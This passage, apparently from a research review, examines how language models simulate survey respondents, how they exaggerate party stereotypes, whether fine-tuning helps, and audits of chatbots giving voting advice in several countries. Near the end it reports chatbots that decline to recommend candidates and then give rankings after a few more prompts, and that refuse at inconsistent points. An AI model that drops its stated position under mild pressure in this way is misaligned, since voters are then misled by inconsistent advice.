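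Bang and colleagues' alternative, *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, gives each simulated person specific ways of departing from the party line and keeps them the same for every question. It adds three things to the usual profile, all drawn at random:

1. The person's engagement with politics is high (25% of people), medium (35%) or low (40%).
2. Six values, such as tradition, security and personal success, are each "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to the person.
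3. On each issue, the person is about as liberal or conservative as most people who share their politics, or "somewhat" or "noticeably" more so in one direction.

The third step depends on the first. Based on Converse's account, the method has highly engaged people always keep to the party line, while people who pay little attention often depart from it. For each issue, the method draws a number z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person departs somewhat if z is more than 0.4 × k from zero and noticeably if it is more than 1.2 × k away, where k depends on engagement. With medium engagement, k is 1.6, so people stay with their party on 48% of issues and depart noticeably on about 5%. With low engagement, k is 0.6, so they stay with their party on 19% and depart noticeably on 47%. Over the whole simulated public, about half of all positions depart from the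 party line.

One of the resulting prompts describes a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. Compared with most people who share his politics, he is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks and more conservative on taxes. The model reads this description before every question and gives a probability for each answer.

The next step is *sharpening*, which makes the person answer more consistently:

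new probability of option k = p_k^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With an exponent of 2 (τ = 0.5), the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance of getting the same answer twice rises from 38% to 50%. Bang and colleagues used τ = 0.15, an exponent of about 6.7, which raises the first option to 97% and the chance of a repeated answer to 93%. Sharpening is mathematically the same as lowering the temperature, whereas the usual remedy is to raise it. Sharpening works here because the lasting departures already make people different from one another.

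The last step calibrates the answers to published overall survey results and, where available, results by party. It keeps the simulated people in the same order on each question, so someone who was more conservative than another person before calibration does not end up more liberal than them. None of these steps uses real individuals' answers, although Bang and colleagues used individual answers from half of one survey to choose the settings.

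### How much the lasting differences help

On the first survey with Qwen, the method reached 95% of human reliability. Its cross-issue correlation was 1.10 times the human level, close to the floor of 1.06. Its simulated people switched sides in 7.4% of repeat answers. Its correlation error of 1.68 was no better than that of the usual remedies, so the gain at these settings was in consistency.

Comparing the methods at equal reliability is fairer, so the next table gives each method's correlation error when its reliability is 90% of the human level. It also compares the new method with the best alternative that could reach that level.

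| Survey and model | Human floor | Best alternative | Lasting departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, taxes and other policies, Qwen | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.65 |
| Redistribution, guns, abortion, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.11 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Climate, taxes and other policies, Gemma | 1.10 | 2.16 | 1.70 |
| Redistribution, guns, abortion, Gemma | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

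The new method had the lowest error in all six cases, though its lead in the last could easily be due to chance. Its excess error over the human floor was 18% to 66% smaller than the best alternative's, but its total error was still 1.3 to 2.2 times the floor. The method also reduced, but did not eliminate, simulated people's overreaction to news-style texts. Without sharpening or calibration, Qwen's response fell from about six times the human response to about four times.

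To test whether a longer prompt helped by itself, Bang and colleagues replaced the political additions with hobbies and daily routines. With the same sharpening and calibration, the correlation error on the first survey with Qwen was 2.10 for this placebo and 1.68 for the political additions, so the content of the additions mattered.

In another control, Bang and colleagues tested whether the language model needs to read about the departures. They took the model's answer probabilities for a plain profile and applied the same random departures arithmetically. On a seven-point scale, each step in the conservative direction multiplied an answer's probability by a further factor of about 2.7 for a person who was "somewhat" more conservative, and about 7.4 for one who was "noticeably" more conservative. At 90% of human reliability, this reduced Qwen's correlation error from 2.51 to 1.74, about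 nine-tenths of the full method's improvement. For Gemma, it reduced the error only from 2.51 to 2.46, while the full method reached 1.70. Gemma's probabilities may be so concentrated on one answer that multiplying the others by these factors makes little difference.

With Qwen, most of the benefit came from giving people lasting differences of any kind, and little depended on the model's understanding of politics. The link between engagement and departures also contributed less than the theory behind it might suggest. Removing the link slightly lowered the correlation error on the first survey, though it made people less consistent. Removing the departures raised the error from 1.68 to 1.85 for Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 for Gemma.

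The prompt also has to name every issue. When Bang and colleagues stated departures from the party line on only three of the five issues in the first survey, Qwen's answers on the other two were as closely tied to the rest as they had been with a plain profile. The model therefore still fills in the party line on issues the researcher didn't think to include.

The results on GPT-6.1-Sol were weaker. With calibration to toplines only, the method reduced the correlation error to 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the best alternative. But with party crosstabs, its error was 2.22, higher than the best alternative's 1.91. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure to every question about the issue, so someone described as more conservative on climate was more conservative on every climate question. Correlations between questions about the same issue rose to about twice the human level. The researchers also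 couldn't sharpen the model's answers because they had no access to its probabilities, though its simulated people were already at least as consistent as real ones. The method's advantage was least secure on GPT-6.1-Sol, which had the strongest party stereotypes of the three models.

### Why a realistic crowd doesn't help with one person

The departures are random, so they contain no information about any real individual. Suppose a simulated public correctly has 65% of conservatives wanting abortion to be illegal and 35% wanting it to be legal. If a chatbot used one of these simulated conservatives to represent a real conservative user, the two would agree about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Always assuming that the user wants abortion to be illegal would be right 65% of the time, so the more realistic simulation gives a worse guess about the individual.

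Even without added randomness, models' answers can vary between people in ways that don't match how those people actually differ. *Plausible but Not Valid* examines 30 employees' answers about whether they dislike change. Across 31 models, the simulated answers had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the same people's real answers. The simulated answers were much more strongly correlated with whether the profile described recent changes at work as relevant to the person (−0.72, compared with −0.14 among real employees).

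For advice, asking for percentages is the most useful of these remedies. An estimate that a third of conservatives want abortion to be legal gives a chatbot a good reason to ask the user's view before recommending how to vote. But *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* points out that the share of a group who give an answer is not the same as the probability that one person would give it. The two match only while the chatbot knows nothing about the user beyond the label, because anything else the user reveals can change the probability for that user.

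## Does training on people's real answers correct it?

Calibration works only on questions that real people have already answered. *Fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on a particular dataset, could in principle also help with new questions. A model trained on thousands of survey questions might learn how well a label usually predicts people's answers, and so stop exaggerating. Results so far are mixed, largely because researchers have trained models toward different goals and evaluated them in different ways.

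### What a training example looks like

Each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. The prompt contains a description of a person or group and a question with lettered options. Training raises the probability of the right letter. To save computing power, most researchers use *LoRA*, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers.

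What counts as the right letter matters a great deal. Suppose again that 65% of conservatives want abortion to be illegal and 35% want it to be legal. Researchers can train on each person's own answer, on the group's percentages, or only on the group's most common answer. With individual answers or percentages, the standard training loss is

loss = −0.65 × log(q) − 0.35 × log(1 − q)

where q is the probability the model gives to "illegal". The loss is lowest, at 0.65, when q is exactly 65%. A model that puts 99% on "illegal" has a loss of 1.62, so training pushes it away from the caricature. If the data contain only the most common answer, the loss is just −log(q), which is lowest when q is 100%. Training then teaches the caricature.

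Training on individual answers therefore gives the same result as training on percentages, given enough data. Using percentages is more practical because it requires only published crosstabs. But crosstabs don't show which answers came from the same person, so a model trained on them can't learn how people combine their views.

### New questions and new groups

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of training on percentages. The researchers built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,229 Pew survey questions and the answers 22 groups gave to each, about 70,000 distributions in all. They used it to train four base models from 2023 and 2024, then tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

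The paper measures error with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance responses would have to move along the answer scale for the model's distribution to match that of real people. Mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" therefore counts less than mistaking it for "very unlikely". On the Pew questions, training reduced the error from 0.138–0.173 to 0.094–0.106, depending on the model. Two samples of real people differ by 0.031. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of up to 46% compared with the best alternative, but its main results table supports 32–42% across the two tests.

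The next table shows the results by party and ideology for the smallest model, Llama 2 7B. Giving every option the same probability would produce an average error of 0.178.

| Group | Before training | After training | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 0.202 | 0.111 | 0.025 |
| Liberal | 0.192 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| Moderate | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Conservative | 0.169 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
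| Very conservative | 0.208 | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Democrat | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.016 |
| Independent | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.016 |
| Republican | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.019 |

Before training, the model's errors were clearly larger for Republicans than for Democrats, but afterwards they were close. Training also helped with groups missing from the training data, SubPOP. It closed about 45% of the gap between the model's errors and the human floor for age groups, which SubPOP doesn't include, compared with 47% for the groups it does include.

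But this doesn't show that training corrects exaggeration, because Llama 2 7B may not have been exaggerating to begin with. Suh and colleagues found that before training, the model's predictions for people with a given level of education were no closer to those people's real answers than its predictions for other levels were, so it was hardly using the label. After training they were closer, even for levels of education missing from the data. Training therefore made the model use the label more, whereas an assistant like GPT-6.1-Sol would have to learn to rely on a label less. For party, the Wasserstein distance doesn't show whether the remaining errors push the parties apart or together, so it can't show whether training corrected exaggeration.

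More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the dataset produced 72–78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models, Mistral 7B, would need 25 times as much data to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07, or about 80,000 questions if the groups stayed the same.

They also tested an earlier method that fine-tunes models on text from different communities and combines their answers. It got a group's most common answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for simple prompting. But its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than giving every option the same probability.

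### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two papers from September 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning restores the variety in people's answers.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small assistants on individual answers from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They measured variety with the *collision probability*, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical:

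C = Σ_k p_k²

For a 65–35 split this is 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545, and for a 99–1 split it is 0.98. They divided the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio of 1 is ideal and a higher one means the model's answers vary too little. Before training, three of the models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

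Training on a smaller dataset could make a model worse. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, but early training on the General Social Survey raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* used 100,000 individual answers from the World Values Survey to train two models, and tested them on 10,000 answers to six new questions. Spread is the standard deviation of the simulated answers within a country, divided by that of the real answers. Distance is again the Wasserstein distance, but in points on the answer scale, so the figures aren't comparable with Suh and colleagues'.

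| Model and training | Correct answers | Spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, before | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 70B, preference pairs | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, individual answers | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, preference pairs | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for popular answers | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

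Training on individual answers or preference pairs raised accuracy by 8.2 to 14.6 points and reduced spread by 0.05 to 0.14. The accuracy is less impressive given that always choosing the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time. General post-training had reduced spread more than the survey training did. Its first stage cut the spread of Tulu's base model from 1.22 to 0.59 while adding less than a point of accuracy. Some of the lost spread was excess, because the base model's answers varied more than real people's.

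Much of the disagreement between the papers comes from how they collected the answers. Skobelev and colleagues read the probability the model gave each option. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* mainly used a temperature of zero, so the model always gave its most likely answer. Suppose fine-tuning works perfectly, and the model gives 65% and 35% to two answers for everyone with a certain description. Its collision ratio is 1, so it passes the first test. At a temperature of zero, however, the model gives the 65% answer for all of these people, so its answers have no spread and it fails the second test.

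*The Limits of Simulated Societies* calculates that if a model knew everything the descriptions reveal and always gave the average answer for people with that description, the spread of its answers would be only about 0.31. A falling spread can therefore mean that a model is learning to predict better. This could account for the whole loss of spread in the Qwen model trained on individual answers, because the paper tested that model only at a temperature of zero.

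It can't account for the models trained on preference pairs. When the paper drew their answers at a temperature of 1, which uses the model's own probabilities, the spread rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 for Tulu and from 0.62 to 0.65 for Qwen. These models had become too certain, and the training objective is the likely reason. Each pair contained a respondent's real answer and a different answer that someone else had given, and training taught the model to prefer the real one. For a question with two answers and a 65–35 split, the ideal result of this method is

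new odds = old odds × (0.65 / 0.35)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, as in the earlier formula for post-training. The paper set β to 0.05, which makes the exponent 20. A model that began with even odds would end at about 240,000 to 1. Training stops long before that point, but it moves the model toward certainty even though the data contain both answers in the right proportions.

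The reward for popular answers failed for a similar reason. The model got a higher reward for an answer that more people in the country had given. With a 65–35 split, always giving the more popular answer scores 1.00 per question, while matching the real split scores only 0.84. As that incentive would predict, the paper's model lost most of its remaining variety.

The data also differed. Skobelev and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions, while *The Limits of Simulated Societies* trained on 15 questions and tested on six others. The number of examples can't explain the worse result, since that study used far more than 3,000. But 15 questions may be too few to teach a model how much people usually disagree. Suh and colleagues trained models on thousands of questions, and those models did improve on new ones, though more than half of the gap to the human floor remained.

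The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Plain training on individual answers can restore variety on questions the model has seen, and preference training can remove it. Nobody has yet checked the probabilities that the plainly trained Qwen model assigns to the answer options on the six new questions, which would show whether its answers really lost variety.

Skobelev and colleagues' result is also narrower than "fixes" implies. A model that reversed the split, with 35% of conservatives for "illegal" and 65% for "legal", would have a perfect collision ratio. On the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples amount to about eight answers per question, which is enough to learn that people disagree but hardly what they think about each issue. The predicted percentages kept getting more accurate as the data grew into the millions. Training on all the data cut the median total variation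 distance from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. For respondents whose answers were not used in training, it was still 0.19–0.28, although some of that is chance because many of these groups were very small.

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSurvey*, also found that fine-tuning made models more accurate without bringing the distribution of their answers within groups closer to the real one. They fine-tuned three small models on interviews and survey records, then had them predict whether people felt positive, neutral or negative about topics such as social mobility. Accuracy was 55–57%, compared with 40–45% when the same models were instead given a few examples in the prompt. The distance from the real distribution was 0.30 for both versions of Mistral, and slightly larger after fine-tuning for the other two models.

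### A test registered before the survey

A model may do well on an old survey because its training text included the results. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by publishing their predictions before the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey began. They simulated 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that would be added in 2026, about topics such as local businesses, transport and housing. Two other versions of the model were further trained on the 2025 or 2024 survey.

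The study was meant to help survey designers choose questions, so it tested whether the model could rank the questions correctly, for example from least to most divisive. The table gives rank correlations with the real order. Its last column shows how well two random halves of the real respondents agreed.

| Questions ranked by | GPT-4.1 | Trained on 2025 | Trained on 2024 | Two human halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
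| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Black–White difference | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

After fine-tuning, the ranking by variance improved but the ranking by average answer did not. Both fine-tuned models passed the threshold for variance that the researchers had set in advance, and plain GPT-4.1 did not. This doesn't establish that fine-tuning helps, because with only 22 questions a rise from 0.31 to 0.44 could easily be chance. The fine-tuned models still underestimated how much people's answers varied.

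The last row is the most relevant to political stereotypes. Plain GPT-4.1 could barely predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals, and it got the direction of the difference right about half the time. Training on the 2024 survey seems to have helped a lot, but training on the more recent one didn't. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model trained on it may already have been trained on real answers to them. There was also little to predict, because conservatives and liberals in Baltimore differed by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations on these questions. Even between the two halves of the real sample, the order of the questions by this difference was barely consistent.

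### Beating the party program

Predicting what one person wants is a different task from matching a group's percentages. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested individual prediction with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a public website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right.

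The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half of the volunteers. Each prompt gave a person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, followed by two policies, and they included every pair in both orders. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. The best model, Llama 2 7B, was right 77% of the time, and the next three were right 69–70%.

They compared the models with a *bundle rule*, a pure political stereotype that assumes left-wing people always choose the policies in Lula's program and conservatives always choose those in Bolsonaro's. A model that relied only on the party line could at best match this rule, so a model that consistently beats it must be using something else. An accuracy score alone can't show whether a model does this, as the earlier lookup-table example illustrated.

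The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, one for each combination of model, voter's side and candidate's program. When left-wing volunteers chose from Lula's program, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The three exceptions were all for left-wing volunteers choosing policies from Bolsonaro's program. A stereotype does the most harm on these choices, because they go against the volunteers' political label, and three of the six models did not beat the rule on them.

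When both policies in a choice came from the same program, the bundle rule could do no better than chance, but the models were right 65–77% of the time. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, also describes a test in which GPT-3.5 was given a summary of the program of each person's preferred candidate instead of being fine-tuned. The fine-tuned version reproduced the volunteers' overall preferences better, especially when it had been trained on a quarter or half of them.

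This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models' predictions reflected more than the party line, but not that they reflected much about individuals. The models were tested on new people but on the same policies they had seen in training. A model could learn from the training half that nearly everyone supports clean energy, and then predict that support for everyone. In the Chilean study, a rule that always picked the more popular proposal beat the language models. Gudiño and colleagues don't compare their models with such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the policies' popularity.

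The models were also less accurate for conservatives than for left-wing volunteers, even after the researchers trained them on equal numbers of each. When the researchers swapped the order of two policies, some models gave consistent answers less than 70% of the time.

### Does fine-tuning reduce the weight of party?

No published study seems to have measured how much weight a model gives to party before and after fine-tuning. The profiles in Skobelev and colleagues' study and *The Limits of Simulated Societies* don't mention party or ideology. Suh and colleagues' models do receive political labels, but the published results give only the size of the errors, not their direction. In Brazil there was no useful baseline, because before fine-tuning the models always chose whichever policy was presented first.

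This would not be difficult to measure. Bang and colleagues compared how much of the variation in models' answers is explained by party with how much is explained by party in people's answers. Researchers could repeat that comparison before and after training, using questions left out of the training. They could also shuffle the party labels among the profiles and see how much accuracy drops. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), a study of predicting votes, does this with a logistic regression fitted to survey data. Shuffling party identification lowered the regression's accuracy by about 31 points, roughly four times as much as shuffling age, the next most important predictor. The same test on a fine-tuned language model would show whether it relies on party more than the regression does.

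Training on real answers, with party included in the profile, should shrink an exaggerated gap between the parties' answers, because the training loss penalizes overconfidence. This should hold at least for questions like those in the training data.

Training on people's real answers would probably do less to correct the links between a person's views. Suh and colleagues and Skobelev and colleagues trained their models on one question at a time, so nothing in the training rewarded a model for giving the same simulated person a consistent set of opinions. A model could learn every party's percentages perfectly and still simulate very inconsistent people, as Bang and colleagues' simple sampler did.

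## What happens when the filled-in profile is used for political advice?

Princeton CITP (2026), a technology policy center at Princeton University, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for information about elections, depending on the survey question. Some people also ask a chatbot which party or candidate to support. To answer from a short self-description, the chatbot has to fill in the user's missing views and then match them to a party, and it can make mistakes at both steps. It also has to choose between predicting the user's vote, as in the delegate instructions described earlier, and judging the user's interests, as in the trustee instructions.

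### From a self-description to a party

Voters in several European countries can already use *voting advice applications*, websites that ask for their views on a few dozen policy questions and find the party that agrees with them most. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, compare a chatbot with a standard matching formula of this kind, which adds up a voter's disagreements with a party:

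distance to a party = Σ_i w_i × |x_i − z_i|

Here x_i is the voter's position on issue i, z_i is the party's position, and w_i is how important the issue is to the voter. The party with the smallest total is the best match.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm conservative, and immigration is the issue I care about most." The message doesn't state a position on any issue, so the chatbot has to guess the user's position on each one. In this example, positions run from 1 (left) to 11 (right).

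| Issue | Importance | User's real view | Chatbot's guess | Center-right party | Far-right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Climate | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Taxes | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The user's real views are at a distance of 6 from the center-right party and 30 from the far-right one. The chatbot's guesses are at a distance of 16 from the center-right party and 8 from the far-right one, so it recommends the far-right party.

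The wrong guess on taxes doesn't affect the recommendation, because the two parties agree on taxes. The guesses on immigration and climate are both too far to the right, and together they change the recommendation. Neither mistake would have changed it alone. With the correct position on immigration, the distances would have been 6 and 18, and with the correct position on climate, 13 and 17. Models that exaggerate the correlation between views on different issues will often make errors like this, since they move a person's views on every issue in the same direction.

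### Complete views, wrong party

Most tests of voting advice state the voter's views in the prompt, so they mainly measure how well a model matches views to parties. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 voters in Germany's 2025 election. The voters had placed themselves on an 11-point scale for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The model received no other information about them and handled 20 voters at a time. The researchers then applied the formula to the same voters, taking the parties' positions from a survey of experts.

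Gemini and the formula chose the same party for just under 70% of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 19% for the formula, and the far-left Die Linke to less than 2%, compared with 5%. It also hardly ever recommended BSW, a small party that is hard to place on a left-right scale. Gemini usually identified the voter's side of politics correctly. Most of its extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and it recommended the center-left SPD to most people whom the formula had matched with Die Linke.

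Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible causes. Gemini's training data may have covered the AfD more than smaller parties, or Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. It may also recommend the party with the strongest position on the voter's side of an issue, rather than the party whose position is closest to the voter's. This would explain the extra recommendations for the AfD, but it should also have produced extra recommendations for Die Linke. Another possibility is that Gemini filled gaps even here, by inferring that people who want less immigration also agree with the AfD on issues the survey didn't cover.

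Despite these errors, following the advice would have matched just over half of the voters with a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and about 12% with a party further away. The predicted benefit was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. These figures cover only three issues, though, and people had other reasons for their votes.

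The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found a stronger version of the same pattern when it tested four chatbots before the October 2025 election (*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). It used the statements from two voting advice applications to build profiles that matched each party, then asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile. It built 200 profiles for each party in parliament, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025).

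DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that chatbots gave 30% of their recommendations to the far-right PVV and 25% to the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. There were at least 11 parties, each with the same number of profiles, so these two should have received at most 18% between them. One chatbot gave them more than 80% (University of Amsterdam, 2025). The chatbots almost never recommended parties in the political center, even for profiles that matched those parties' positions.

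The authority calls this a vacuum cleaner effect, because one party on each side draws in most of the voters there. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick whichever party seems a safe choice for that side. This resembles the stereotyping of people described earlier, except that here the model treats one party as typical of everyone on the left or the right. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. But familiarity would fit the authority's later finding that chatbots overlook local parties when people ask about municipal elections, reported in NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*.

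In Hungary, chatbots failed to recommend the party that went on to win the April election. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report from the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), describes tests of the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini about three weeks before the vote. The researchers gave each chatbot views that exactly matched a party's positions and asked whom to vote for, ten times per party.

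| Result | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Put Tisza first, given Tisza's views | 0% | 10% |
| Mentioned Tisza at all, given Tisza's views | 20% | 70% |
| Put Fidesz first, given Fidesz's views | 50% | 100% |

Fidesz was the governing party and Tisza its main challenger. When ChatGPT was given Tisza's views, it named the small Democratic Coalition as the closest match in half of its answers. Tisza later won a two-thirds majority, but Simon (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, does not claim that the chatbots affected the result.

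Each cell has only ten answers, so a single answer changes a percentage by ten points and the exact figures mean little. The difference between the two parties is still too large to be chance. The most likely cause is outdated information, because every answer to the Tisza profile also discussed parties that weren't running. If so, a fuller description of the voter would not have helped, since the chatbots' mistake was about the parties.

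### One opinion and eleven parties

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested much sparser profiles during the last week of campaigning for Japan's February 2026 election. They sent 36,300 prompts, with web search turned on, asking five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to choose one of 11 parties for an invented voter. The prompts gave the voter's gender, region and whether they lived in a city, and usually one opinion on the issue that mattered most to them. The opinions covered 12 issues, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion on each, and a control version left the opinion out.

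A single opinion could change the share of recommendations for a party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender changed it by at most 7. All five models often recommended the Japanese Communist Party in response to left-leaning opinions. They were not recommending it by default, since at most 7% of each model's answers did so when no opinion was given.

The next table compares the models' recommendations with the parties' own positions, taken mainly from a newspaper questionnaire. The last column shows how much each opinion changed the share of Communist recommendations, from the least to the most affected model.

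| Voter's opinion | Parties leaning the same way | Communist position | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 8 | Agrees | +34 to +100 |
| Don't amend the constitution | 3 | Agrees | +37 to +98 |
| Protect social insurance benefits | 0 | Neither | +16 to +96 |
| Cooperate with China | 4 | Neither | 0 to +60 |
| Accept more foreign workers | 3 | Leans toward | −7 to +6 |
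| Stop taxing food | 10 (some tax cut) | Agrees | −7 to +6 |

Someone who opposes amending the constitution could just as well vote for the Social Democrats or Reiwa Shinsengumi, another left-wing party, as for the Communists. Wanting to ban corporate donations is an even weaker reason to vote Communist, since parties on the right also want a ban.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the Communist Party making its website and newspaper freely available while major Japanese news organizations block AI companies' web crawlers. The party's site was among the most cited sources for four of the five models, and models often classified its newspaper as independent journalism. Miyazaki and Hall accept that this classification isn't clearly a mistake, because the newspaper's site looks like any other newspaper's.

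Some of their own results count against this explanation. Both versions of xAI's Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they had some of the largest shifts toward the Communists. The researchers also repeated the experiment after the election with web search turned off. The shift stayed about as large in five of the seven models that gave usable answers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and weakened substantially only in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the models must therefore have learned to associate left-leaning opinions with the Communists during training. The party's open website could still be responsible if it was in their training data.

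Stereotyping is another plausible explanation. A model may infer from one left-leaning opinion that the voter is left-wing, fill in the other 11 issues accordingly, and choose the party that best fits the result. That would explain why GPT-5 Mini and Gemini recommended a party that took neither side on cooperation with China to people who wanted it. But the other three models rarely did this, and none of the five often recommended the Communists to people who wanted more foreign workers or no tax on food. If the models simply matched left-wing people with the Communists, they would have done so on those issues too.

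The recommendations can also be read more charitably. If someone says that banning corporate donations matters most to them, it is reasonable to recommend the party that has campaigned hardest for a ban, and the questionnaire doesn't show which party that is. Some issues were also framed differently in the questionnaire than in the prompts. On social insurance, for example, the parties had to choose between higher payments and lower benefits, while the invented voter wanted payments based on people's ability to pay.

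Researchers could help to separate these explanations by asking the models what they assumed about the voter's other views, or by giving them all 12 positions of a Social Democrat. If the models still recommended the Communists after seeing all 12, assumptions about missing positions could not be the reason.

### Small effects in real accounts

All of these tests used invented conversations or survey records. Princeton CITP studied 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, voting and political news through each person's own account. It sent every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations turned on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated how far each answer favored Democrats or Republicans on a scale from −3 to +3. They were given no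 information about which answers had used memory.

Memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or a bit less than 0.1 points on the scale. An answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

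Princeton CITP (2026) repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. The shift toward the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance. When asked whom the user should have voted for, ChatGPT now named a better candidate in 34 of 616 answers. Half of those 34 answers came with memory off, so that half did not depend on what ChatGPT remembered about the user.

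These effects are much smaller than those Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found when users stated their politics. One reason may be that many accounts contained little about politics. Asked to describe what it knew from past conversations, ChatGPT reported political topics for 41% of the users in the first audit. If the whole effect came from those users, it would average about 0.24 standard deviations (0.10 / 0.41) among them, which is still only about 0.2 points.

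The audits measured the slant of ChatGPT's answers, not whether it had guessed each user's views correctly. If a conservative Democrat and a liberal Democrat both got answers that leaned slightly more Democratic, the average slant would be the same whether or not those answers suited them. The results are good evidence that memory has little effect on the typical answer, but weaker evidence about what happens when a user volunteers a political label and asks for a recommendation.

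### Declining, or giving a range

The simplest way for a chatbot to avoid acting on a bad guess is to decline to give voting advice. Chatbots often decline at first but soon give advice anyway. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of five chatbots with three invented New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative opposed to gun regulations. All five declined to recommend candidates when first asked. After two or three prompts, including one that said the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini provided a list. In Hungary, ChatGPT and Gemini often said they couldn't tell people how to vote and then ranked the parties.

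In the Japanese experiment, models declined to choose a party at the wrong point. When the prompt included no opinion, GPT-5 Mini refused 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%, but Gemini almost always chose a party when the prompt included one. With web search off, Claude Opus 4.6 always refused when the prompt included no opinion and never refused when it did. A voter who has stated one opinion has still left out 11 of the 12 issues, so this is when the model has the most gaps to fill with a stereotype.

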